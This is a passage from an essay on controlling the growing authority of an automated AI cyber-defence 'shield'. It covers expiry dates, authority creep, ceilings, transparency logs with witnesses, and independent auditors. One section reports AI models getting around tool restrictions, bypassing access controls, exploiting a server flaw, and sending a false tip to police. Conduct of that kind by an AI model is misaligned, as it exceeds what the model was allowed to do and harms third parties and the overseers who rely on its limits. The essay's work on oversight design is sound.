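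The early vote addresses much of this objection. An attacker may know the expiry date, but not whether the approvers will renew the entry. If they decide against it, the operators have 30 days to patch the weakness, train staff to act by hand or propose a narrower entry. The approvers can keep the result confidential during that time, although they have to tell the affected centers, and a well-placed intruder might read the message. Staggered dates also help, because only a few entries might lapse in any month and an attacker usually has to get past the others.

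The change can also be gradual. Under Britain's coronavirus law, the government had up to 21 days to end the temporary provisions if Parliament voted against keeping them. Section 702's nine months are much longer, so the 2026 lapse is poor evidence about the danger of losing a power. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's figure that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program, but the agencies haven't yet had to work without it.

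Nine months would be far too long for a shield, since the system could keep using it for three-quarters of a one-year term after losing permission. Entry 41 needs only enough time to finish what it has started. If it expires while a center is offline, the current block can run to its 30-minute limit, but the shield may not start another. The rule should make this explicit so that a center's owner doesn't wonder whether to obey. Some lawmakers similarly feared that companies might stop handing over data under Section 702 while they challenged their orders in court. A court had enforced such orders after the 2007 act lapsed, which makes a successful challenge less likely.

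People who fear a gap may also look for another way to fill it. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two senators asked the government to look for other ways to watch the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing the surveillance. A shield's operators might try to restore entry 41 as an emergency addition. They should be able to do this only if a real attack meets the usual conditions for emergency additions, because an approver's decision to let an entry lapse is not an emergency.

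If the approvers drop an entry that was the only thing stopping a very fast attack, an attacker who waited will succeed. But a permanent entry also helps patient attackers, because they can study it for years, learn how to avoid its trigger or set it off at a hospital, and count on finding it unchanged.

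## Preventing the growth of authority from one incident to the next

Expiry dates make the approvers review every entry again, but only one at a time. Even if they judge each entry sensibly, they can still end up with a library that nobody would have approved as a whole.

Suppose, for illustration, that each entry has a 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident, and the approvers always judge the protection worth that risk. If accidents are independent, a library of 40 entries has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of causing at least one in a year. With 100 entries, the chance is about 87%. The approvers voted 60 times on whether to accept another 2%, but never on the total increase. Each addition may have been worth it at the time, but the benefits of entries overlap, while their risks mostly add up. A new entry that stops an attack early may make two older ones mostly unnecessary,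 though those two are still as likely to misfire as before.

### Why incidents favor additions

After an attack, investigators can name the data centers that the agent reached, and a hospital can describe the operations it postponed, so the value of an entry that would have stopped the attack is obvious. The harm that the entry could cause is much harder to picture. If entry 41 disconnects the wrong center about once a year across all 200, each owner faces about a 1-in-200 chance per year and has little reason to oppose the entry.

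An engineer who proposes removing an entry runs the same risk of blame as approvers who let one lapse. But if the removal spares a clinic a wrongful lockout, the engineer gets no credit, because nobody knows the lockout would have happened.

A wrongful disconnection creates pressure to restrict the shield, but it may get less attention than an attack the shield fails to stop. A clinic that loses its records for 20 minutes may not report it, whereas an agent that spreads through half the network will be in the news.

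### Crises and the growth of government

In *Government Growth*, the economist Robert Higgs describes a "ratchet effect" in which governments expand during wars and depressions and afterwards give up much, but not all, of what they took, so each crisis leaves them permanently larger. American government spending was 7.5% of GDP in 1913, 12.1% in 1920, after the First World War, and 19.7% in 1937, well into the Great Depression. Wartime powers also survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Opinion shifts too, and Higgs argues that many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had come to support it by the end of the Second World War.

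Tyler Cowen, another economist, thinks most of this growth would probably have happened without the wars. He points to Sweden, which avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression but has one of the largest governments in the developed world (quoted in Econlib, 2014). Higgs's own table supports the point. Swedish spending rose only from 10.4% of GDP in 1913 to 10.9% in 1920, then reached 60.1% by 1980.

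Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, tested the ratchet on Swedish and British data going back to the early 19th century. If the ratchet drives government growth, government's share of the economy should rise more in bad years than it falls in good ones. They found some sign of this between the world wars, though it seemed short-lived. They found stronger evidence of lopsided growth in Britain after 1948, but it came from rapid spending increases in good times. They concluded that the ratchet does not explain the growth of government spending in general.

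The critics seem to be right about spending, but authority may be different. Higgs distinguishes a government's size from its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and its power to coerce, and notes that these can grow at different speeds. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately increased the American government's scope and power but had no major effect on its spending for two decades. A test of spending could therefore miss a ratchet in legal powers, just as a count of how often a shield acts would miss a library entry it has never used. The critics' evidence also matters to a shield's founders because it suggests that authority can grow even in years without a crisis, and controls that apply only after incidents would miss that growth.

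### How a 2001 law came to cover new groups

Within days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized the president to use military force against those who had carried out the attacks or harbored the attackers, which in practice meant al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The executive branch had also asked for open-ended authority against other terrorist groups, but Congress refused, according to Human Rights First's *Statement for the Record*.

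The law came to cover other groups anyway, without Congress amending it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government reasoned that the law covered al-Qaeda, the organization responsible for the attacks. It argued that under the international law of armed conflict it could also target "associated forces," meaning organized, armed groups that had joined al-Qaeda in fighting the United States. The government traced the Islamic State back to al-Qaeda in Iraq, which it had counted as an enemy under the law since 2004. It therefore concluded that the law covered the Islamic State, even though the group had since broken with al-Qaeda.

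Each step is at least arguable, but together they turned a law about the attackers of 2001 into permission to fight a group that did not exist at the time. Human Rights First's *Authorizing the Use of Force Against ISIS* points out that the term "associated forces" does not appear in the law. Government lawyers had refined some of these arguments in court while defending the detention of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. According to Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, the Obama administration then used them to bring groups in Yemen and Somalia under the law. People were already used to the arguments from the detention cases by the time the administration used them to justify killing.

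The law did little to force the government to go back to Congress. It had no reporting requirement of its own, although a Congressional Research Service memo notes that the older War Powers Resolution still required reports on deployments. It also had no expiry date, which Lauenroth thinks allowed Congress to avoid the subject. For a time the public could not check which groups the government counted under the law. In 2013 a Pentagon spokesperson argued that the list should stay classified because releasing it would boost the groups' credibility, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. Campaigners were still calling for the law's repeal almost 24 years after Congress passed it, as Veterans for Common Sense's *Letter to Congressional Leadership Calling for Repeal of Legacy AUMFs* (2025) shows.

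In its *Annual 1264 Report on Legal and Policy Framework*, the government did accept that the law does not cover every group that commits terrorist acts, and it listed the groups it thought were covered. Some flexibility was also unavoidable, because an enemy can split or change its name. Entry 41 would be useless if its trigger named one AI agent and the attacker could release the same agent under another name. The main weakness was that the people who wanted to use the authority also decided how far it reached. If a shield's operators are unsure whether an entry covers a new kind of attack, the approvers should decide, and they should treat a wider reading as an expansion of the entry even if its text stays the same.

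### Four ways a library can grow

The library's authority can grow through new entries, which is the easiest kind of growth to see. Expiry dates slow it, but if approvers renew nearly every entry, the library will still become several times larger. Operators can also widen existing entries, perhaps by labeling the change a correction.

Entries can also combine into a power that nobody approved. Suppose entry 50 lets the shield move a hospital's files out of an isolated data center, and entry 51 lets it search any files it moves for copies of an agent. Together, they let the shield read a hospital's patient records by first isolating the data center that holds them. The approvers would probably have refused a single entry that granted this power. A check for conflicts between entries wouldn't find the problem, because these two are compatible.

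Legal scholars call this kind of change function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks similar to the last, but the system can end up doing something different in kind, such as reading medical records when it was built to cut network links. For Koops, calling a change function creep is partly a demand to debate it. The operators then have to give their reasons for the change, even if those reasons turn out to be good.

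Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that this treats creep as an exception, when companies build such systems to be repurposed. An employer that installed one to control entry may later use it to track attendance or check that workers wear face masks. People also notice creep only by comparing a system with its supposed purpose, so Kornweitz asks who gets to define that purpose.

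Kornweitz's main example involves no change in the software. The World Food Programme kept biometric data on people receiving aid in Syria and announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to US intelligence. Palantir had no access to personal data, but Red Crescent workers who had helped collect the data feared that the Syrian government would take revenge on them for supplying American agencies. A power can therefore do harm before anyone uses it. A hospital might similarly leave the shield after learning that entries 50 and 51 make its records readable, even if the shield has never read one.

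Finally, an entry can permit more than before when a more capable AI model carries it out, even if nobody has edited the entry or combined it with another.

### Five extensions of 25%

When the founders approved the shield, no entry could cause an outage longer than 30 minutes at any one site, and they recorded this limit in the founding baseline, which states the system's total authority. Entry 41 has the same limit. Suppose the rules let operators lengthen a time limit by up to 25% without a full review. After each of the next five incidents, the staff report that they needed slightly more time to take over, and the operators extend the limit.

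| Extension | New limit | Increase over the last version | Increase over the founding baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 minutes | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 46.9 minutes | 25% | 56% |
| 3 | 58.6 minutes | 25% | 95% |
| 4 | 73.2 minutes | 25% | 144% |
| 5 | 91.6 minutes | 25% | 205% |

The limit ends at 30 × 1.25⁵, or about 92 minutes, and every extension complied with the rule. The harm to a hospital may grow faster than the limit. If its staff can work from paper records for an hour before they have to postpone surgery, the first three extensions do little damage and the fourth does a lot, though it looks no different to the operators.

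If reviewers compared each change with the last version that had a full review, as under medical device law, the second extension would go to the panel. That would stop operators from avoiding review, but it might not stop the growth. Once the panel approves 46.9 minutes, that becomes the new reference point. Even five careful reviews could lead to 92 minutes, because each panel would be deciding only about the extra minutes. If reviewers instead compared each change with the founding baseline, which doesn't move, the approvers of the fifth extension would have to explain why the shield should be able to cut off a hospital for three times as long as the founders accepted.

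### A more capable model under the same rules

The shield's real authority is limited to actions that an entry's text permits and that the model running the shield can carry out. When the operators install a better model, the shield may be able to do more of what the text permits, so its real authority can grow even though the text is unchanged.

Suppose entry 55 lets the shield search an infected data center for copies of an agent for up to 10 minutes. When the approvers voted, the model could examine a few thousand files in that time, but its successor can read every file in the building, so the 10-minute limit no longer protects anyone's privacy.

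A better model may also find new ways to carry out an authorized response. Entry 41 permits the shield to block a center's traffic, and the original model did this by sending a command to the center's own equipment. If that equipment doesn't respond, a more resourceful model might fill in a form on the telephone company's website asking the company to shut down the center's line, which also serves a fire station.

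Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real behavior of this sort. In several cases, Claude models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. They got data that a website had put behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services, which give a web page a second address, to get around limits in their page-fetching tool. In other cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description.

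Anthropic found minimal harm in these cases and considered them much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. These cases are weak evidence that upgrades make the problem worse, because Haiku 4.5 is one of the company's smaller models. But they show that a model can treat a limit on one tool as an obstacle to finishing its task, and a more capable model can usually find more ways around it.

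The drafters can make an entry depend less on the model by listing the exact commands the shield may send, instead of the result it should achieve, and having access controls block all other commands. Entry 55 could limit the number of files as well as the minutes. The operators should also treat a new model as an expansion until the verifier has compared it with the old one and found no new actions. Companies can search very large sets of records for particular actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that scan flagged.

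All this takes time, and meanwhile the shield runs an old model against attackers who may already have a new one. Exact commands also make an entry more likely to fail when a center replaces its equipment, because the shield can't adapt them.

### A baseline and a ceiling

A useful founding baseline describes what the shield can do in total, including the longest outage it can cause at one site, how many sites it can cut off at once and what data it can read. It should also record the powers that the founders considered and refused. The draft that Congress rejected in 2001 is strong evidence that legislators did not mean to authorize war on every terrorist group, and a shield's approvers should have similar evidence of the founders' intent when they vote.

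A baseline goes out of date. If 300 more data centers join the shield, a limit of three isolated centers at once may be far too low. The baseline also retains whatever the founders overlooked. If only governments and operators write it, they may measure authority by the number of centers and minutes affected and leave out the effects on patients. This is why Kornweitz's question about who sets the baseline matters, and why hospitals should help write it.

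The founders need a ceiling as well as a baseline, because a baseline shows the approvers how much authority has grown but doesn't stop them from adding more. They might set the ceiling for each measure at 50% above the baseline, so that no entry could cut a center off for more than 45 minutes. That would allow the first 25% extension but not the second.

The shield needs ceilings on both total outage time and the length of each outage. Entry 41 never has more than three centers offline at once, so it can cause at most 72 center-hours of outage a day. That total is the same whether the limit on each outage is 30 minutes, which lets the shield cut off 144 centers in a day, or 92 minutes, which lets it cut off about 47 for much longer. A ceiling on total outage time would therefore miss all five extensions. A ceiling on the length of each outage would catch them, but it would miss an increase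 from three centers at once to nine.

Operators can also gain power outside the library. Garben (2017) describes "competence creep" in the European Union, where financial incentives, non-binding rules and even treaties outside the EU's institutions can extend its influence into matters that belong to its member states. A shield's operators might offer cheaper membership to centers that promise to disconnect themselves whenever the shield recommends it. Those centers would go offline even though no library entry would let the shield disconnect them. The founders should count such promises toward the ceiling.

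The main drawback of a ceiling is that it will sometimes block an entry that would have stopped an attack. The founders can reduce this risk by reserving some room for emergency additions.

### Removals, restrictions and permanent bans

The founders could require the operators to remove one entry for each one they add. This would keep the library at 40 entries and give the operators a reason to look for entries to remove. But they will give up whatever they value least, which may be an entry that could never have hurt anyone. They might also propose trivial entries so that they have something to trade later. A better rule would require them to remove an entry that grants a similar power. For example, to add a new way of cutting off a data center, they would have to give up an old one. This rule could still remove a defense the shield needs, and the new entry should get a full review regardless.

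Incident reviewers should also have to consider whether less authority would have reduced the harm. Anthropic responded to its models' break-ins largely with restrictions. It reported in August that it had built a classifier that detects when a model tries to probe or escape its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, it restricted some types of internet access during testing, according to IANS. Restriction was the natural response because the AI had done too much in those incidents. But when a shield has failed to stop an attack, the question of whether less authority would have helped will seem irrelevant, and reviewers may answer it with a stock sentence.

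One solution is to have a member of each review panel draft a specific restriction, which the panel must then vote on. This adds work at a busy time, and the panel will probably reject most of the drafts. The operators should also hold a full review after every wrongful disconnection. If they review only successful attacks, nearly all their evidence will support giving the system more authority.

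Some actions should never enter the library. The founders might permanently forbid the shield to use force against people. Emergency entries are already barred from touching the approval rules, the records or the off switch, and the founders might extend that ban to every entry. The drawback is that a forbidden action may one day be the only one that works, and people will then have to carry it out themselves.

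A shield also has to do something when it reaches a forbidden step. Legal scholars Fantin and Vogiatzoglou proposed building limits into police prediction software so that it would pause in doubtful cases and wait for a person. Kornweitz replies that the pause itself can hurt people, such as those waiting for the system to process a document. Drafters should therefore decide in advance what state the shield leaves things in when it stops, as entry 41's drafters did with its timer.

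If the library reaches a ceiling, only the founding body should be able to raise it. Under the 2001 law, officials could extend the war to a new group without asking Congress, and Congress could avoid voting on it. With a ceiling, the founders would have to decide openly whether to give the shield more power than they originally allowed. However, bringing together governments, hospitals and cloud providers from several countries could take months. Frightened founders may also raise the ceiling as readily as a frightened panel would, so each increase should have its own expiry date. The founders should also compare each later increase with the original baseline, or the ceiling will creep upward as the time limit did.

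### When the threat really has grown

Operators may answer that attackers are becoming more capable and that a shield with fixed authority will fall behind. Growth alone doesn't prove creep. In the case against Higgs, Durevall and Henrekson link much of the growth in Swedish and British spending to the creation of public education, health care and other services, which many people wanted whether or not there was a war. A library can likewise grow because attackers have found methods that the old entries can't stop.

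Their ratchet test can help tell the two apart. If a library grows because of the threat, its authority should shrink about as readily when the threat falls as it grew when the threat rose. Suppose the operators add three entries whenever serious attacks rise by 10 a month and remove one whenever attacks fall by 10. After five rises and five falls, attacks are back to their original level, but the library has 10 extra entries. The operators would need some other justification for those. They would also need one for entries added while attacks were steady or falling, unless the attackers' methods had changed.

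A staged release lets the operators compare data centers that have entry 41 with those that don't. If agents spread no further from the centers without it than from the centers with it, the entry may be unnecessary. The operators should choose the first centers at random where they can, because starting with unusually well-defended centers would make the entry look better than it is. Attacks are rare, so the comparison could still take years.

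It also helps to compare how the shield uses an entry with the reason the approvers gave for adding it. If they added entry 41 to stop agents that copy themselves, but the shield mostly uses it against ordinary malware, its purpose has changed. The new purpose may be good, but nobody has approved it. A public list of the groups American forces were fighting under the 2001 law would have shown a similar shift early on.

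Attack counts deserve some suspicion because the operators usually collect them, and a better sensor will find more attacks even if attackers are doing nothing new. Harm is harder to inflate, and an outside body could measure it by counting the centers that agents took over and the patients hospitals turned away, then asking how many of those cases a patch would have prevented.

Some cases will stay unclear. The founders could then allow the extra authority for one more year and require the operators to say beforehand what result would persuade them to give it up.

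## Records and audits of library changes

If the operators say in advance what result would persuade them to give up an extra power, someone has to be able to find the original wording a year later. The operators keep most of the files and would benefit from a version that favors them, so outsiders need records that the operators can't secretly change.

### What an outsider should be able to check

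An auditor from outside the shield should be able to establish:

- which entries are in force, in what exact wording, and when each expires
- who proposed, tested and approved each one, and how each approver voted
- what evidence the approvers had in front of them
- whether the shield that is running matches the library they approved

The power grid's yearly database of automatic schemes only partly covers the first two points because it can leave out detailed settings. A shield's record should also include renewals, suspensions, rejected proposals and changes of AI model. It should begin with the founding baseline so that nobody can rewrite the baseline later.

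The last point is the hardest to check. An auditor can start by comparing hashes, which are short strings that software calculates from files. Changing one character of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the files running at a data center have the same hashes as the approved versions, they are identical to them.

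But a hijacked machine could report the correct hash while running something else, so the auditor should copy the files directly from the equipment at randomly chosen centers. If someone has altered entry 41 at 10 of the 200 centers, an auditor who inspects 20 centers has a 34% chance of missing all 10. Four such audits in a year, each with a fresh random sample, would reduce that chance to about 1.3% if the alteration stays in place.

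The auditor should also compare the shield's list of actions with the data centers' own outage records. If a hospital's data center lost its links for 20 minutes and the list shows no matching action, either the equipment failed or the shield acted without recording it.

### How an append-only log works

The best working model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. If an authority mistakenly issues a certificate for the bank's site to a thief, the thief can pose as the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes how authorities can record certificates in logs that anyone may read. The aim is for browsers to refuse unlogged certificates. According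 to DigiCert (2026), a certification authority, Google, which makes the Chrome browser, told authorities to log all their certificates by June 15, 2026.

Suppose a log holds eight records, A to H. The log's operator hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until one hash is left. The operator signs and publishes this last hash, called the root. Since each hash depends on the hashes it was made from, changing any record changes the root.

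| Level | Hashes at this level | Hash needed to prove that C is in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | D |
| Pairs | AB, CD, EF, GH | AB |
| Fours | ABCD, EFGH | EFGH |
| Root | ABCDEFGH | None, because the checker already has it |

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the three hashes in the right-hand column. The checker hashes C, combines the result with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and adds EFGH to get a root. If this matches the published root, C is in the log. (The log puts a different marker in front of a record than in front of a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off one as the other.)

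Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof that a record is included. For a log of 1,024 (2¹⁰) records, the proof therefore takes only 10 hashes, or 320 bytes with a common type of hash.

At 12 additions a year, a library will take decades to reach 1,024 approvals, so anyone interested could keep a full copy of the log. Short proofs become useful if the shield also logs every test and every use of an entry. At 10,000 records a day, the log would hold 3.65 million records after a year, but a proof would need only 22 hashes, few enough for a small device to check before it carries out a command.

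The tree can also show that nobody has changed earlier records. When the log held only A to D, its root was ABCD. Anyone who saved that root can ask for EFGH, combine the two and check whether the result matches the current root. If someone had altered B in the meantime, it wouldn't match. Other sizes of log need a few more hashes, but never more than 11 for a log of 1,024 records.

The founders could use these proofs to make unrecorded entries useless. The equipment at each data center would block traffic under entry 41 only after checking a proof that the log contains the entry word for word. An operator could not use a 60-minute version without recording it first.

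Certificate Transparency is looser than this. A log's operator gives the authority a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate within a fixed period, and browsers can accept that promise. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice that period before anyone could find it in the log. The promise can also fail. In January 2022, a message in the discussion *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* reported that for seven days browsers could have accepted timestamps for records that outside readers could not retrieve. In newer kinds of log, according to the engineer Filippo Valsorda, software checks the proof of inclusion itself. A shield should also check this proof, since even an emergency entry takes an hour or two to test and can wait a little longer.

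### One log, two histories

A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log, showing hospitals one in which entry 41 lasts 30 minutes and the data centers' equipment one in which it lasts 60. Both would pass every check described so far, because each is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that people have to trust the log's operator unless they can compare the roots they receive.

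Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes independent monitors called witnesses. A witness signs a log's new root only after checking that it extends every root the witness signed before. People who use the log accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

More than half of the witnesses must sign a root. If there are M witnesses and a root needs N signatures, two conflicting roots can both get enough signatures only if at least 2N − M witnesses sign both. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10, at least five would have to break the rules by signing both. With a threshold of seven, none would, because the operator could show one history to seven witnesses and the other to seven more.

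Transparency.dev has placed 15 witness devices with custodians it trusts, but one team, TrustFabric, supports the whole network, and the organization wants more independent groups to run witnesses. A shield's witnesses should include the hospitals, the cloud providers and several governments, preferably using software from more than one source.

Most failures of Certificate Transparency logs so far have been accidents. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log, and attributes only one to a security compromise. In four cases the log's signed roots contradicted one another. In 2021 a single flipped bit, perhaps caused by a cosmic ray, gave one record in a log called Yeti 2022 the wrong hash. The operator could have repaired the log only by finding a record that matched the wrong hash, which is practically impossible.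 Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) explains that web users noticed nothing. The system can tolerate such losses because certificates can carry timestamps from several logs.

A shield should likewise record everything in at least two logs with different operators, and its equipment should keep accepting proofs from before a failure. Otherwise one flipped bit could put the whole library out of use. The shield also needs a plan for moving old records. According to Aas's *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025), Let's Encrypt, a large certification authority, planned to close its older type of log entirely on February 28, 2026. That is acceptable for web certificates because they expire, but a shield's auditor may need to see who voted for entry 41 ten years earlier.

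### What a log cannot show

A log can prove that four approvers signed entry 41 on a certain day and that nobody has changed the text since, but not that they read the entry or that approving it was wise. If the log includes the hash of a sensor record, auditors can confirm that they have the same file the approvers had, but that file may have been false from the start. The witnesses won't catch this, because they never judge the contents of a record. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check that a log is working properly but forget to check whether its contents are safe to rely on.

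Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs, made a mistake of this sort. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the company learned of them from outsiders and found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Its own monitoring didn't raise alerts for certificates of that type. The company also hadn't filtered its alerts well enough and had left them off for some of its domains because there were so many, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*.

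A hospital that received every record from the shield's log would soon stop reading them. Each center should get an alert only when a change could affect it, and the founders should pay someone to read the rest of the records.

### How much to publish

Public records also help attackers. Laurie and colleagues note that certificate logs reveal little-known web addresses, which may show what software a company runs. A trigger is more sensitive, because anyone who read the trigger for entry 41 would learn that it exempts registered transfers.

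| Approach | What outsiders can check | What an attacker learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | The whole entry | How to avoid the trigger, or set it off at a hospital | Attackers may use a flaw before anyone repairs it |
| Publish the action but not the trigger | What the shield may do to them, and for how long | What will happen once the shield detects an attack | The public can't tell if the trigger becomes looser |
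| Show everything to cleared auditors only | Nothing directly | Nothing, unless an auditor leaks it | Everyone else has to trust the auditors |
| Publish after a delay | The whole entry, some time later | Old triggers, which may resemble current ones | A bad entry can do harm before the public sees it |

Full publication might have let an outside engineer notice the gap for registered transfers before an attacker did. It is safest for the parts of a trigger that an attacker can't avoid. An agent that needs to spread has to start copies of itself somewhere, so its makers gain little from learning that the shield checks for this. They would gain more from learning the exceptions and exact thresholds.

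The founders could combine these approaches by immediately publishing each entry's action, scope, time limit, votes and main trigger condition. Cleared auditors would also see the exceptions and thresholds immediately, and everyone else would see them a year after the entry changed or left the library. This later release should be automatic, because operators who can postpone it will find reasons to do so.

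Hashes make the delay easier to accept. The operators publish the hash of the secret part on the day of the vote, and when they release the text a year later, anyone can confirm that it is the one the approvers saw. They should add a long random number to the text before hashing it. Without one, an attacker who suspected that the trigger's window was between three and six minutes could hash every likely wording and look for a match.

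There is some evidence that auditors with security clearances can bring secrets into the open. Members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board may read classified material, and Defense One (2025) credits the board with a major role in revealing abuses of Section 702, the surveillance law that lapsed in June 2026. Lawfare cites the board's then chair as saying that its first investigations after Edward Snowden's leaks led the government to declassify more than 100 facts.

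### Why anyone should accept the shield's authority

Suppose entry 41 disconnects a hospital's data center. If the hospital is sure this was a mistake, it might reasonably ask why it should put up with the shield at all. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, address the same kind of question about bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They distinguish having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. If an institution has that right, people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, whether or not they like each one. For instance, someone who has agreed to a club's rules has a reason to follow even a silly one.

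In their view, such an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. It should also not persist in violating basic human rights, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and should act in line with its stated goals and procedures. They treat these last three conditions as matters of degree, so an institution that falls short on one may still deserve support if the alternatives are grim.

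Outsiders usually can't tell whether a shield meets these conditions, but they can tell whether its operators answer their questions. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution that persistently withholds the information needed to judge it should be presumed illegitimate, just as a buyer suspects a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it. They favor "a very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency." A shield's operators could therefore keep a trigger secret, but they should have to justify each secret to the auditors and publish the number of secrets.

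Audit records provide direct evidence about two of the conditions. They can show whether entry 41 has stopped agents that a patch would not have stopped, and whether the shield uses the entry for the purpose its approvers recorded.

Releasing documents isn't enough, though. Buchanan and Keohane want the information to be affordable, easy to understand and sent to the people who hold the institution to account, and those people must want to use it. Outsiders should also be able to challenge who those people are. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. A shield could likewise be fully accountable to the cloud providers that pay for it and not at all to patients.

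The standard is probably too weak for a shield, because it was designed for institutions that generally don't coerce anyone directly. A government can defy a trade ruling and accept the consequences, but a hospital has no chance to defy a shield that cuts its links within seconds. The founders should treat the standard as a minimum and add a right to a hearing and compensation after a wrongful disconnection.

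Research on procedural fairness, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, gives another reason for hearings. People are generally more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if they could explain their side and the official seemed neutral and respectful. Much of this research concerns police and courts, where people meet the official who decides, so it may apply less well to software. It also measures what people believe, and a polite hearing could make a hospital content with an entry that is still harming its patients, so a hearing can't replace an audit.

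### When audits become rituals

The accounting scholar Michael Power doubts that more auditing means more control. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, he describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as it spread from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power worries that auditors often check an organization's paperwork and procedures instead of its work, and that the organization learns to produce what they check. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answers critics of the earlier book with a model in which the audit trail shapes the organization that leaves it.

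This could easily happen to a shield with an excellent log. If auditors count completed forms, the verifier will favor tests that fit the form, and approvers will write reasons no one can fault. After a few years, every record could be in order even though nobody had checked whether entry 41 still worked.

Auditors can guard against this by spending most of their time on the equipment. They could arrive at a center unannounced, ask the staff to stop a drill halfway through, and time how long the links take to return. The founders can also test the auditors by having someone put a harmless altered file on one machine and seeing whether the auditors find it. But any fixed routine will become predictable, so the auditors should keep changing what they check.

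### Auditors who can lose their seats

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the commission on the September 11 attacks recommended it. The board has five seats for members of both parties, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* describes how this left only Beth Williams, a Republican.

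With only one member, the board lacked a quorum and could no longer open or close investigations, although its staff could continue earlier ones, according to The Record. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* explains that the board had already begun a new project on Section 702, so the staff or Williams could still publish a report, but the board as a body could not.

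Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, alleged that the only purpose of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The White House replied that the Constitution lets the president remove people who exercise executive power. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the two back to work, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that although the law didn't expressly protect members from removal, the court inferred that protection from the board's design as a nonpartisan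 body of experts. The government appealed, and a brief by Members of Congress (2025) supporting the two members lists oral argument for October 28, 2025.

So even members who won their first case had lost about four months. The dismissals also mattered abroad, because the board's independence is part of the legal basis for an agreement that lets companies send Europeans' data to the United States, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Similarly, a foreign hospital might join a shield because it trusts the auditors, and would lose that reason if one government could dismiss them.

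The approvers need fixed terms and their own budget, and the auditors need stronger protection because they may have to embarrass the approvers too. The founding agreement should list the only grounds for removing an auditor, so that no court has to infer them. Several bodies should each appoint one auditor, and auditors should stay in office until their successors take over. If only one auditor remains, that auditor should still be able to open an investigation.

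The agreement should also block all expansions while there are too few auditors for a quorum. Operators who wanted a stronger shield would then have a reason to keep the auditor positions filled. However, a government that disliked the shield could prevent expansions by refusing to appoint auditors. Deputies would make that harder, and existing entries would stay in force until they expired.

### Britain's proposed compact

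An international agreement might eventually give outside auditors some support. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. One would have developers be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Another would let independent experts check that developers were managing those risks.

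An audit of a shield most needs these two things, but the compact is only a proposal. It concerns companies that develop AI, which may not be the ones operating a shield. The announcement doesn't specify who would choose the experts, what they could see or whether they could stop anything. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, so domestic rules may not fill those gaps soon.

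A separate British bill on cyber security would cover data centers and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. A shield's auditors could compare those reports with the operators' account of each incident.

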